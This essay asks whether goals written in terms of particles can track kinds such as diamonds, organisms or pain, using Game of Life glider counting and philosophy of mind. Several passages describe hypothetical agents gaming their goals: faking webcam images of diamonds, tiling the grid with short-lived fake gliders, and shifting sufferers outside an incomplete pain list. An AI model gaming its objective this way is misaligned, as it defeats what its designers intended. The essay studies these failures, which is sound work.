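# Can a goal written at the level of physics reliably track higher-level kinds?

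## What the question asks and what success would require

Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state or history of the world a number, which the agent tries to make as large as it can. The rule can be written in the vocabulary of basic physics, so that its input is the position of every particle and it has no terms for people, minerals or money. But hardly anything people want appears in that vocabulary. They want diamonds, or living things, or an end to pain, which are higher-level kinds, meaning categories that are not terms of basic physics. The question is whether a goal about particles can pick out such kinds, and keep picking them out when physicists revise their theories or when a powerful agent pursues the goal as fully as it can.

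### Particles, sensors and everyday things

A microstate is a complete description of a system in the vocabulary of its most basic physical theory. For a row of a hundred tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, a microstate lists all hundred directions, which gives 2^100 possible microstates, or roughly 10^30. Physicists seldom want that much detail, so they group many microstates together and treat each group as one state, which is called coarse-graining. Grouping the microstates by how many magnets point up leaves just 101 states. The lecture notes *Revision of equilibrium statistical physics* describe a less drastic version, which averages the magnets around each point, and add that there is no fixed prescription for how large an area to average over. Physicists must therefore choose how to group the microstates that the theory defines.

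A utility function over microstates assigns a number to each one. According to the physicist Max Tegmark's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a truly well-defined goal would specify the arrangement of all particles in the universe at the end of time, and a utility function has to assign a value to each of more than a googolplex of possible arrangements (a googolplex is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). Nobody could write that as a table, so it would have to be a formula or a program.

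Many goals concern processes rather than single moments, so it often makes sense to assign utilities to whole histories. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, does this for a toy universe of cells. A state gives every cell a value, and a fixed rule turns each state into its successor. A history is a sequence of states, and a utility function assigns a real number to the entire history.

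The obvious alternative is a goal defined over sensory inputs. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, maximizes the values that arrive on its reward channel, regardless of what produces them. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) notes one advantage of this approach, which is that the set of possible inputs stays the same however much the agent's picture of the world changes. But de Blanc finds it unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders care about. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* gives the example of an agent that wants pictures of diamonds on its webcam. It can build a machine that seizes the webcam and feeds it pictures, even if no diamonds exist. Even *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), a mathematical paper that defines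 utility over sequences of perceptions, describes that choice as perhaps its "most philosophically questionable assumption".

Goals about everyday objects avoid the webcam problem, but they presuppose that the agent's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to model the world, already contains those objects. Otherwise, "keep this room at 20 degrees" has nothing to refer to. A goal over microstates also relies on an ontology, that of the best current physics. Such a goal is appealing because everything else in the world seems to depend on what that ontology contains.

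### Why such a function should exist

Philosophers call this dependence supervenience, which means that two worlds cannot differ in higher-level facts without differing in physical facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a painting and a perfect forgery. If the two canvases match in every microphysical respect, they must also match in their arrangement of colours and shapes. The encyclopedia points out that the word "cannot" is important. Supervenience covers possible worlds as well as the actual one. If it covered only the actual world, it would be of little use to an agent choosing between futures, most of which will never happen.

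If higher-level properties supervene on physical ones, then the physical properties determine the higher-level ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination*, this means that sameness in the physical properties implies sameness in the higher-level ones. The extension of a category is everything, actual or possible, that the category applies to. If the extension of "diamond" supervenes on physics, then two worlds in the same microstate contain the same number of diamonds. A rule that gives each input exactly one output is a function, so the number of diamonds is a function of the microstate, even if nobody knows what the rule is.

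The function can need much more input than the physical state of the object being classified. The canvases of the two paintings match, so which one is the forgery depends on who painted them and when. For kinds like forgery or money, the input has to include the state of the whole world and probably its past, which is one more reason to assign values to histories.

### Counting gliders

Toy universes let us see a function of this kind in full. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of square cells, each live or dead. Gardner (1970) explained how to play it with black and white counters. Every cell has eight neighbours, and all cells update at once. Under the rules listed in *Biological arrow of time* (2024), a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a live cell with fewer or more dies, and a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. The microstate is the list of which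 cells are live, and there is no deeper level.

The best-known higher-level thing in this universe is the glider, which, according to LifeWiki's *Glider*, Richard Guy spotted in 1969. It has five live cells. They pass through four phases and after four steps are back in the first one, a single cell further along a diagonal. A glider on its way down and to the right looks like this, with O for a live cell:

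```
phase 1    phase 2    phase 3    phase 4
. O .      O . O      . . O      O . .
. . O      . O O      O . O      . O O
O O O      . O .      . O O      O O .
```

Four phases in each of four directions of travel make sixteen patterns. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020) counts the same sixteen as two forms, two mirror images of each, and four orientations. In that paper, each pattern is a template that fixes the values of 22 cells, made up of the five live cells and all seventeen dead cells that touch them.

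Now let s be a state of the grid. For a cell x and a template k, let mₖ(x, s) equal 1 if the 22 cells in position around x have exactly the values that template k requires, and 0 otherwise. The number of gliders is then

G(s) = Σₓ Σₖ mₖ(x, s)

where x runs over all the cells and k over the sixteen templates. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells that is 160,000 comparisons. Adding up G over the successive states of a history gives a utility function over histories, and an agent that maximized it would be an agent that wanted gliders. The formula itself contains only cells, values and sums. A glider in open space fits exactly one template in exactly one place at each step, so the scan neither misses it nor counts it twice.

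The definition needs the border of dead cells to exclude some patterns that aren't gliders. A scan that checked only the 3-by-3 box would still count a glider if phase 1 had an extra live cell directly beneath the middle of the bottom row. But the middle cell of the bottom row would then have four live neighbours, so in the next step it would die, whereas in a glider it would survive. After that step, the grid would hold seven live cells in the shape of a U. The scan would have produced a false positive, something that satisfies the definition without belonging to the intended kind.

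The full template fixes the number of live neighbours for each of the five live cells, so those cells survive or die as they should. It does not fix what the border cells do, because they also have neighbours further out, and a stray live cell there can cause a birth in the wrong place. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul counted every way of filling in the cells near a glider in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (2024). The glider lasts at least one more step in 183,360,743,800,832 of the resulting configurations, or about one in 786, and perishes in the other 143,876,619,822,432,256.

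The same thing happens in random grids. If each cell starts live with probability p, Beer calculates a density of 16p⁵(1−p)¹⁷ gliders per cell. At p = 5/22, the value that maximises this density, a 100-by-100 grid should contain about 1.2 gliders by chance, and nearly all such gliders disappear at the first step. They count if "glider" means a shape. If it means a thing that travels, the function must score a match only when the right template also matches in the right place one step later. Both versions are easy to write in terms of cells, but facts about the cells don't determine which one the person setting the goal had in mind.

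The definition is also tied to one set of laws. LifeWiki's *Fake glider* lists patterns from other cellular automata that match the glider in at least one phase and then evolve differently. G would still count all of them, even though some travel at other speeds and one travels in the opposite direction.

### Why "self-reproducing pattern" is harder

Life also contains patterns that arguably reproduce themselves. LifeWiki's *Linear propagator* describes one that Dave Greene built in 2013. The pattern starts with 290,096 live cells in a box almost 15 million cells on a side and takes about 237 million steps to copy itself. LifeWiki calls it arguably the first explicit replicator in Life, "depending on the exact definition", but we lack that definition.

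A template for Greene's pattern, like one for the glider, would not help identify the next replicator. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) discusses two replicators from other automata. Langton's loop has 86 cells and copies itself in 151 steps, while Byl's simplified loop has 12 cells and takes 25 steps. The underlying laws also vary. *Fully self-directed replication* (2018) puts the complexity of Life's rule at 18 bits and that of Langton's at 25,056. Philosophers call this variety multiple realizability, and here it means that a list of templates would never be complete.

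A definition would therefore have to capture what all these patterns have in common. "Makes more of itself" is too broad, because it would include red dye spreading through water, which nobody considers an organism. Cotler and colleagues use that example to show that a definition needs some condition of non-triviality, and they report that formally characterizing non-trivial self-replication remains an open problem. John von Neumann designed a self-replicator in the 1940s without providing such a characterization.

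They do provide a necessary condition, which is roughly that there must be a bounded pattern that goes through at least two different shapes and whose copies increase without limit. They say explicitly that this is not sufficient, and Life has a counterexample. A glider gun is a pattern that stays in place and fires off gliders forever. Gliders change shape, and their number grows without limit around a gun, so they meet the condition even though the gun, not the gliders, makes every copy.

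Self-reproduction differs from G because it depends on what a pattern goes on to cause, at any size and in any arrangement of cells, whereas a glider is defined by having one of sixteen shapes. Supervenience holds equally well in both cases. The entire history of the grid fixes which patterns reproduced, in so far as "reproduced" has a definite meaning.

### What would count as success

A physical goal can track a higher-level kind only if some function of the physical facts picks out exactly the members of that kind. This is the easiest requirement to meet, since such a function exists for any kind that supervenes on the physical facts and has reasonably sharp boundaries.

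Someone must also be able to state the function or, failing that, point to it. Stating it means writing down something like G. Pointing to it means either letting the agent find the kind itself, for instance from examples, or locating where the kind already appears in the agent's model of the world. Pointing can fail even when all the facts are present. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that predict its inputs. *Ontology identification* observes that one of those programs might contain an atom-by-atom model of the world without anyone knowing the model's format or how to find the diamonds in it.

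Finally, the function has to stay correct in situations its author never considered, including those an agent creates because they score well. The version of G that scores a single moment fails this test. Suppose an agent can freely arrange the cells of a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges join up. It can lay out copies of phase 1 in 25 rows of 25, with one dead row or column between neighbours, for a score of 625. Every copy fits its template perfectly, but some of the dead cells in the gaps have three live neighbours, so they come alive, and one step later the grid contains no gliders. Random grids would rarely have exposed this fault, because they hold at most one or two gliders, which seldom sit side by side.

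So a proof that the right function exists does not show that anyone can write it down, or that it would hold up under that kind of pressure if they did. "It is all physics in the end" claims only that such a function exists. In the real universe, the natural test cases are diamonds, organisms and experiences, from easiest to hardest.

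## The case for writing goals in physical terms

The case for writing goals in physical terms is that particles determine everything else, and that the everyday words people would otherwise use may turn out to refer to nothing. It does not depend on anyone caring about particles.

### Why the function must exist

If a kind supervenes on the physical facts, some function of those facts picks it out. Butterfield's *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011) explains how to construct one by writing a complete physical description of each possible member of the kind and joining the descriptions with "or". Anything that satisfies the result matches some member in every physical respect, so by supervenience it is a member too.

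Suppose the kind is "mostly up" and the system is a row of four tiny magnets, each pointing up (U) or down (D). The recipe gives a definition with five clauses: UUUU or UUUD or UUDU or UDUU or DUUU. It works the same way for "diamond" or "forgery", with whole histories of the world in place of rows of magnets. If there are infinitely many ways to be a diamond, the list never ends. But Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, holds that quantum mechanics allows the universe only finitely many states, in which case the list is finite.

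The argument needs little agreement about metaphysics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone accepts some version of the claim that the mental supervenes on the physical, including dualists who think mind and matter are separate substances. Philosophers dispute whether a physical duplicate of a conscious person could lack experience in a world with different laws. But an agent can only bring about futures that obey the actual laws, so for its purposes it is enough that the mental supervenes on the physical under those laws.

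The argument requires that values depend only on what the world is like, and some don't. Suppose the universe contains two exact copies of you, one of whom will die tomorrow, and you hope to be the other. A complete history of the particles records what happens to each copy, but not which one you are. Anyone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on the physical ones has a similar problem. But wanting more diamonds or less pain does meet the requirement, and for such goals the existence argument seems to me sound.

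### Souls and other undefined goals

Everyday vocabulary comes with no such guarantee. Tegmark imagines an AI programmed to maximize the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It starts by promoting compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that there is no such thing as a soul. The goal's value is now either undefined in every future or zero in every future, so the goal doesn't favour any action over another.

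Tegmark thinks the goal "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" could also turn out to be undefined. He argues that words like "delicious", "beautiful" and "happy" trace back to preferences that evolution gave to one species, so nothing guarantees that a superintelligent AI would find them rigorously definable. This example is weaker than that of the soul, because "soul" refers to nothing, whereas people are sometimes happy, even if the word "happy" has a messy history and vague boundaries.

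He concludes that the only currently programmable goals guaranteed to remain well defined, as an AI grows more intelligent, are goals in physical quantities alone, such as particle arrangements, energy and entropy. He also lists quantities that one could try to maximize and that he thinks are probably definable in terms of particles:

- the share of all matter that is in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*
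- causal entropy, which Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed as a proxy for future opportunities
- the AI's own ability to predict the future
- the computational capacity of the universe
- the amount of consciousness, which Giulio Tononi equates with a quantity called integrated information

Tegmark does not recommend any of these goals. Maximizing ordinary entropy leads to a uniform universe where nothing changes. Maximizing consciousness could mean preferring ten billion people in unbearable suffering to nine billion happy ones. Humans, he writes, are a historical accident and not the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligent AI with a rigorously defined goal could achieve that goal better by eliminating us. He argues that physical goals would stay well defined but that we have no reason to believe any of them would be good for us, so his paper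 is a poor source for arguing that we should give an AI such a goal.

### How physical the candidates are

Some of the candidates are also less physical than they look. The share of matter in the form of *E. coli* is the mass of the atoms in *E. coli* cells divided by the mass of all the matter in the universe. The denominator is a physical quantity, but to compute the numerator we need a rule for classifying arrangements of atoms as *E. coli* or not. *E. coli* is a higher-level kind, and a rule for picking out such kinds is what we were looking for. The AI's ability to predict the future has the same defect, since someone must first specify which particles make up the AI.

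Entropy is much closer to a description in terms of particles, though defining it still requires choosing how to group microstates. The entropy of a coarse-grained state is the logarithm of the number of microstates in its group (leaving out a constant). Take a row of a hundred magnets in which 25 of the first fifty and 25 of the last fifty point up. If we group rows by the total number pointing up, this row belongs to a group of about 1.0 × 10^29 microstates and has an entropy of 66.8. If we count each half separately, the group shrinks to about 1.6 × 10^28 and the entropy to 64.9. Once the grouping is fixed, however, every microstate has a definite entropy, which could change only if the physics were revised, not because the agent learned something about souls or bacteria. So Tegmark's claim is plausible for energy and entropy, but he has not justified it for the share of matter in the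 form of an organism.

### Tegmark's later work

Tegmark later repeated the claim in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and the notes on the book at sive.rs include it almost word for word. He also retells the story about souls in *Friendly AI* (2017), an excerpt from the book.

His more recent work uses physics differently, to limit what an AI can do while people decide what counts as harm. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful hardware should run only software that carries a proof that it meets a specification, and that humans should decide the specifications. They postpone formalizing "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with easier requirements, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark describes the aim as making harm impossible according to the laws of physics.

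*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Tegmark co-wrote, includes the option of a specification in which neural networks learn which physical states a human concept applies to. Supervenience guarantees that a function of this kind exists, though nobody would have written this one down. Tegmark and his co-authors also concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics is not enough for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on what human cells are like, which nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone. A complete microstate would include the cells, but no real agent has access to one.

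### Reductive utility

The fullest statement of the physical picture comes from a critic, Abram Demski. His *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) describes a view he calls reductive utility, though he admits he might be setting up a straw man. On this view, the possible worlds an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe. The agent's preferences are a utility function U on these worlds. U is computable, which means some program, given a world ω and any margin of error ε, prints a number within ε of U(ω) and then halts.

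The view is attractive because an agent of this kind can care about things it will never observe, which an agent that maximizes a reward signal cannot. Requiring U to be computable also seems modest, because an agent can hardly use a function it can't evaluate. But Demski points out that if the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty and consciousness, U has to contain a beauty detector and a consciousness detector, since its only input is a description of quarks.

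A goal's value can supervene on the physical history without being computable from it. Demski's example is a button that an agent may press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. The history can be written as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day. This string determines the value, so the value is a function of the history. If a program could compute that function to within 1, then, given endless zeros, it would have to halt after reading some finite number of digits, N, and print a number within 1 of −10. But it would print the same number for a history in which the agent presses the button on day N + 1, whose value is 10. So no such program exists.

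Demski takes this as a reason to drop the requirement, and prefers to attach values directly to events the agent can think about, whether they involve tables or quarks. A reviewer commenting on the post doubts that anyone needs uncomputable preferences. The reviewer has a point for practical purposes, because the difficulty disappears if the button has a deadline. Any function on a finite set of histories is computable, since a program can contain a lookup table of all the answers, though the size of that table then becomes the problem.

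### The table and the rule

Butterfield's recipe is in effect a lookup table, a list of every microstate with the answer beside it. Here is how it grows for "mostly up":

| Magnets | Rows in the table | Clauses in the "or" definition | Possible yes/no kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 386 | about 10^308 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 5.8 × 10^29 | about 10^(3.8 × 10^29) |

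A computer that read a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to get through the table for a hundred magnets. But the short rule "count the magnets that point up, and answer yes if they are more than half" gives the same answers, and it works for any number of magnets. Similarly, a 10 by 10 grid in the Game of Life has 2^100 states, but the formula for counting its gliders uses only sixteen templates and 1,600 comparisons.

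Most kinds have no short rule. Ten magnets have 1,024 possible states, and a yes/no kind assigns an answer to each, so there are 2^1024 kinds. There are fewer than 2^1000 strings of zeros and ones shorter than 1,000 digits, and in any given language each string describes at most one kind. So fewer than one kind in 16 million has a description at least 25 digits shorter than the table of its 1,024 answers. Supervenience guarantees that "diamond" corresponds to some function, but it gives no reason to expect that function to have a short rule.

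People learn the word "diamond" from a few examples, which also suggests that diamonds have more in common than their place on a list. However, people learn to sort the things they see and read about. It doesn't follow that they could sort lists of particle coordinates, especially for situations unlike any they have met. Tegmark observes that the vast majority of particle arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, and asks who could say how good they are. Even with unlimited paper, nobody would know what to write in most rows of a table of values. Butterfield's recipe does not help, because it starts from the things that belong to the kind, and whoever writes the goal doesn't know which things those are.

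Evert Beth proved a stronger result for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not" as applied to objects. Suppose a theory in this logic uses physical terms together with the word "diamond", and fixing the physical facts always fixes which things are diamonds. Then the theory implies a definition of "diamond" as a single finite formula in physical terms. Butterfield uses the theorem against philosophers who hoped that higher-level kinds could supervene on physical facts while having only infinitely long physical definitions.

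This narrows the gap between a definition existing and someone being able to state it, but doesn't close it. Van Benthem (2026) points out in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* that one must first put the subject into a first-order language with a background theory, and it is debatable whether that suits the philosophical claim. The formula may also be too unwieldy for people to grasp. Finally, the theorem starts from a theory that already pins down what diamonds are, and writing such a theory for happiness would be most of the work of defining it.

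Hibbard accepts that a utility function can express any complete and transitive preferences, meaning that the agent can compare any two outcomes and its rankings are never circular. But he thinks it is "probably hopeless" to capture human values in written rules, and compares the attempt with machine translation, where statistical learning from actual usage worked better than linguistic rules. He proposes that an AI learn a model of the world that includes its people, let the simulated people explore a possible future, and record how each of them rates it between 0 and 1. The average rating is a utility function over histories that nobody has to write out case by case. Hibbard says that computing it exactly would take more resources than the universe contains, so an AI would have to approximate it.

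## The argument that higher-level kinds have no physical definition

One can consistently hold that the physical facts settle which creatures are in pain and that pain has no physical definition. According to *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024), the view that psychology does not reduce to the physical sciences is still mainstream in the philosophy of mind and of science. The view goes back to papers by Hilary Putnam (1967) and Jerry Fodor (1974). Both were writing about scientific theories, so applying their arguments to a utility function takes some work.

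### Pain in mammals and octopuses

In the later reprint of his paper *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) argues against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain, in the way that temperature is the mean kinetic energy of molecules. He considers the theory coherent but very probably false. People can know they are in pain without knowing anything about their brains, but this doesn't refute the theory, because people also knew that stoves were hot before they had heard of molecules.

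Defenders of the theory that pain is a brain state have to name a physical-chemical state such that any creature is in pain if and only if its brain is in that state. Mammals, reptiles and molluscs must all be capable of being in it, since octopuses are molluscs and, Putnam says, certainly feel pain. It must also be physically impossible for any creature that can't feel pain to be in that state. So the definition must have no false negatives (members of the kind that it misses) and no false positives. It must also hold, as a matter of natural law, for any extraterrestrials that feel pain.

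Putnam concedes that evolution might have produced the same physical basis for pain wherever pain evolved, just as octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells. He calls this an ambitious hypothesis, and it is even more ambitious because the theory covers every psychological state. If hunger has a different physical basis in octopuses than in mammals, the theory fails.

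In a more recent example from Polger, human memory depends on the hippocampus and bee memory on quite different structures called mushroom bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* quotes Terence Horgan's suggestion that the variation could go further, with a single mental state having many neural forms within one person, even at a single moment. Horgan stresses that nobody knows whether this is so.

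Putnam's own hypothesis is that pain is a functional state, meaning that a state is pain because of its place in a network of causes and effects. He describes the network with a machine table. For every combination of an internal state and sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and each movement. For example, a resting creature whose sensors detect damage might have a 0.95 probability of becoming alarmed and a 0.9 probability of pulling away. The table doesn't specify what the internal states are made of, so neurons and silicon could both satisfy it, just as many kinds of computer can run the same program.

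A defender of the brain-state theory could reply that pain is the state of being in either the mammal's condition or the octopus's. Putnam dismisses this reply as ad hoc and says it "does not have to be taken seriously". But someone writing a goal has to take it seriously, because Butterfield's recipe joins descriptions with "or" in the same way. Fodor's paper makes the fullest case against such definitions.

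### Money and Gresham's law

Some everyday laws reduce easily to physical science. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour, and Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, explains how chemistry accounts for this. Each term in the cooks' law has one chemical counterpart: baking soda is NaHCO₃, a sour taste indicates hydrogen ions, and the bubbles contain carbon dioxide. Chemists can show that NaHCO₃ and hydrogen ions react to form carbon dioxide.

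According to Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, sciences such as economics and psychology are unlikely to reduce in this way. Let S₁ → S₂ be a law of economics, which says that situations of one type bring about situations of another. To reduce it to physics, one needs three further laws:

S₁ ↔ P₁  
S₂ ↔ P₂  
P₁ → P₂

P₁ and P₂ are terms of physics, and the last line is a physical law. The first two lines are bridge laws, which link a higher-level term to a lower-level one.

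Fodor requires bridge laws to link natural kinds, because bridge laws are supposed to be laws. By natural kinds he means roughly the categories that appear in the laws of some science. Many true descriptions don't pick out a natural kind. For example, many events consist of something being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law of nature applies to them for that reason.

Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend the poorer coin and hoard the better one. Fodor accepts that every monetary exchange is a physical event and obeys the laws of physics. But an exchange can involve strings of wampum (shell beads), dollar bills or signing a cheque. He argues that a physical description covering all exchanges would have to be "wildly disjunctive", a long list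 of unrelated conditions joined by "or". He thinks it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if the things on that list formed a physical kind.

Fodor argues that even if each item on the list obeys a physical law, the list as a whole may not. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and another that friction causes heat. It follows that whenever there is either sunlight on green plants or friction, there is either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. This is true, but Fodor doubts that anyone would call it a law or think that "carbohydrate synthesis or heat" names a kind of thing.

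He doesn't present this as a proof. He explains kinds in terms of laws, admits that people who disagree about one will disagree about the other, and says he does not know how to break out of the circle. He also says that every kind in economics could turn out to match one in physics, though he considers this very unlikely.

Fodor holds that every event economists study is a physical event, but that the categories they sort events into are not physical categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction between individual things and their types with the string "1 1 2", which contains three numerals but only two types of numeral. Each payment is a physical event, just as each numeral is a physical mark, but on Fodor's view no physical type matches the type "payment".

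Fodor argues that if economists had to use physical categories, they would need as many kinds of money as there are physical forms of it, and a separate version of Gresham's law for each. The encyclopedia gives a similar example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, rushes to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw and what the emergency number is can predict that the next digit will be 1. But there are potentially unlimited physical ways to learn the number, notice a crash and dial, so someone who described only nerves and muscles could not state the generalization that covers them all.

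### Physical duplicates of different kinds

In these examples, one kind has many physical forms. Things of different kinds can also have the same physical form, as the painting and its perfect forgery do.

The best-known case is Donald Davidson's Swampman (1987), which *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014) discusses at length. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. His body breaks up into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into a physical replica of him. The replica moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson argues that the replica can't recognize his friends, because it has never met them, and that its sounds don't mean anything.

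Many people will find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts, but much easier to accept that he isn't a member of *Homo sapiens*. Millikan explains that biologists use "species" to mean a group united by descent. An animal just like a dog is not a dog unless it was born of other dogs. Swampman has no ancestors, so he doesn't belong to the human species.

Millikan also argues that biologists could not define humans by a shared inner structure instead of by descent. Almost every human gene exists in more than one version, and the less common versions often have essential functions. Drawing a physical boundary around all possible swamp people would be equally hopeless, because changing any one of them a molecule at a time could produce a continuous series of possible objects that leads to an elephant or the Eiffel Tower.

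Millikan calls groups like species "historical kinds". Their members resemble one another because they were copied from one another or from the same models, or because the same environment shaped them. Some artefacts form historical kinds too. All 1969 Plymouth Valiants came from the same plan, so someone who has repaired a few can guess which parts of the next one will have worn out.

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) argues that biological functions also depend on history. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped spread the genes for building hearts and so helps explain why this heart exists. If an accident produced a molecule-for-molecule double of you, the thing in its chest would pump blood, but pumping would not be its function. A heart too diseased to pump still has that function. A definition based on what an organ can do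 now would therefore disagree with Millikan's in both cases, counting the double's organ as a heart and leaving out the diseased one.

Millikan expects many readers to find this verdict on doubles perverse, but replies that nothing remotely as complex as a human double has ever existed without the right history. In our world, an organ's present abilities indicate its function as reliably as red litmus paper indicates acid, although turning litmus red isn't what makes something an acid. Someone writing a goal can rely on such an indicator only as long as things keep arising in the usual way. An agent that could assemble bacteria atom by atom could fill the world with cells that look exactly like *E. coli* but have no ancestors. Whether these cells would count towards Tegmark's share of matter in the form of *E. coli* depends on whether the goal's writer meant a structure or a lineage.

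Some philosophers reject the thought experiment altogether. *Why Swampman would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* argues that it fails on its own terms because Swampman comes into existence suddenly and in a different place from Davidson. That may be a good reason not to draw conclusions about what Swampman thinks, but he still isn't anyone's descendant, which is all that the argument about species requires.

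Putnam (1975) makes a similar point about words in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but a different compound, XYZ, which tastes the same and quenches thirst equally well. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, an Earthling and his counterpart could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings when they said "water". Yet the Earthling's word applied to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ. The two could not match molecule for molecule, because human bodies contain a lot of water, but another of Putnam's examples avoids this problem. He can't tell an elm from a beech, and on a version of Twin Earth where the two words are swapped, his exact double means beech by "elm".

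A goal written in physical terms can distinguish H₂O from XYZ by the molecules in a glass, but it has trouble identifying what people mean and want. For example, an agent whose goal is that people get the trees they ask for can't tell from the state of Putnam's brain alone whether to deliver an elm or a beech.

These cases have a consequence for utility functions, though none of these philosophers draws it. Suppose a function f takes only the physical state of a single body as input. Davidson just before the lightning and Swampman just after it are in the same state, so f must give the same answer for both. If "human" is a historical kind, Davidson is human and Swampman is not, so f misclassifies one of them, however complicated it is.

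Widening the input to the present state of the whole world may not be enough either, as the Game of Life shows. A block is a square of four live cells, which stays unchanged forever if nothing disturbs it. Three live cells in an L shape also turn into a block in one step:

```
before   after        before   after
O O      O O          O .      O O
O O      O O          O O      O O
```

The two final grids are identical, so no function of the present grid can distinguish an old block from one that has just formed. A function of the grid's history can, using only the previous step. In our universe, if the basic laws also work in reverse, as physicists usually assume, a complete description of the present would determine the past. But a function of the present would have to reconstruct millions of years of ancestry.

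A function that takes the whole history as input could trace a cat's ancestors and check whether earlier hearts pumped blood. Its author would still have to define "copy" and "because" in terms of particles. Defining "copy" would be difficult for the same reason as defining a self-reproducing pattern in Life. To determine whether a heart exists *because* earlier hearts pumped blood, the function must compare what happened with what would have happened if they hadn't, so it needs the laws of physics as well as the record of events.

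### What a law needs and what a goal needs

Fodor concludes that no law links monetary exchange to a physical kind. But a goal needs only the right extension, not such a law. It must apply to every monetary exchange that could occur and to nothing else. Fodor grants that some physical description applies to exactly the exchanges that actually occur. He says such a description must exist if every event is physical, and he imagines an "immortal econophysicist" who might find it when the universe is over.

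Fodor has three objections to this description. It would not name a physical kind, it would not hold as a matter of law for all the exchanges that could have taken place, and only going through the cases one by one could convince anyone that it was correct. He does not discuss goals, so we can only infer how far each objection applies to them.

The description in a goal doesn't have to name a physical kind. A utility function can add up payments made in wampum, dollar bills and cheques, even if the total appears in no law of physics. Fodor's own example of something that isn't a kind is the set of events within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. No science has laws about such events, but given the tower's coordinates, they would be far easier to define physically than pain or money.

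The complaint about possible cases is more serious, since a goal also has to rank futures that never happen. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, explains how a definition could do so without being a law. If it is a law that all metals expand when heated, then in every world the laws of nature permit, each metal either expands when heated or is made of green cheese. Nobody would call that a law, but it could not be false without some law's being false. In the same sense, pain coincides with the list of every physical state that could realize it, joined by "or". That is enough for a goal, since no agent can bring about a future that breaks the laws of nature. (Jaegwon Kim turned this equivalence against Fodor and argued that pain is no more a scientific kind than jade, which is two different minerals.)

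So the wildness of the disjunction does not by itself refute the idea of a goal written in physical terms. The more worrying problem for the author of a goal is that nobody has a complete list of the disjuncts. According to Block, Fodor later distinguished closed disjunctions from open ones. "Jade" is closed because only jadeite and nephrite could be jade in any possible world, so an author can simply list both minerals. "Pain" is open because a silicon creature, or one that nobody has imagined, might feel pain even if none ever has. A list compiled from known cases would include the states of mammals and perhaps octopuses, but would miss those of any other creature that could feel pain.

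Such a list can leave out almost every case. A list of a trillion ways in which a hundred magnets can be "mostly up" would include only about one in 6 × 10^17 of them. The magnets don't need a list, because counting how many point up shows whether any arrangement qualifies. Putnam and Fodor give reasons to doubt that pain and money have a comparable rule in physical terms, though they don't prove that there is none.

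How much harm an incomplete list does depends on the goal. An agent that wanted more monetary exchanges, but whose list was written before people could pay by phone, would overlook a convenient way to get them. The harm would be much worse if the agent wanted less pain. If its list left out pain in silicon creatures, a future full of their suffering would score as well as one with no suffering. The agent could even raise its score by moving sufferers from bodies that are on the list into bodies that aren't. Adding every state that might conceivably be painful would reduce false negatives but introduce false positives.

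Pointing to examples is an alternative to writing a list, and Putnam's account of "water" shows when it works. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as most of what people call "water". The speaker doesn't need to know what makes something the same liquid, which chemists may take a long time to discover. The method also covers samples that nobody has tested, because all water has the same hidden structure. If Putnam is right, pain has no such structure, so "the same physical state as this", said of a human in pain, would leave out an octopus in pain.

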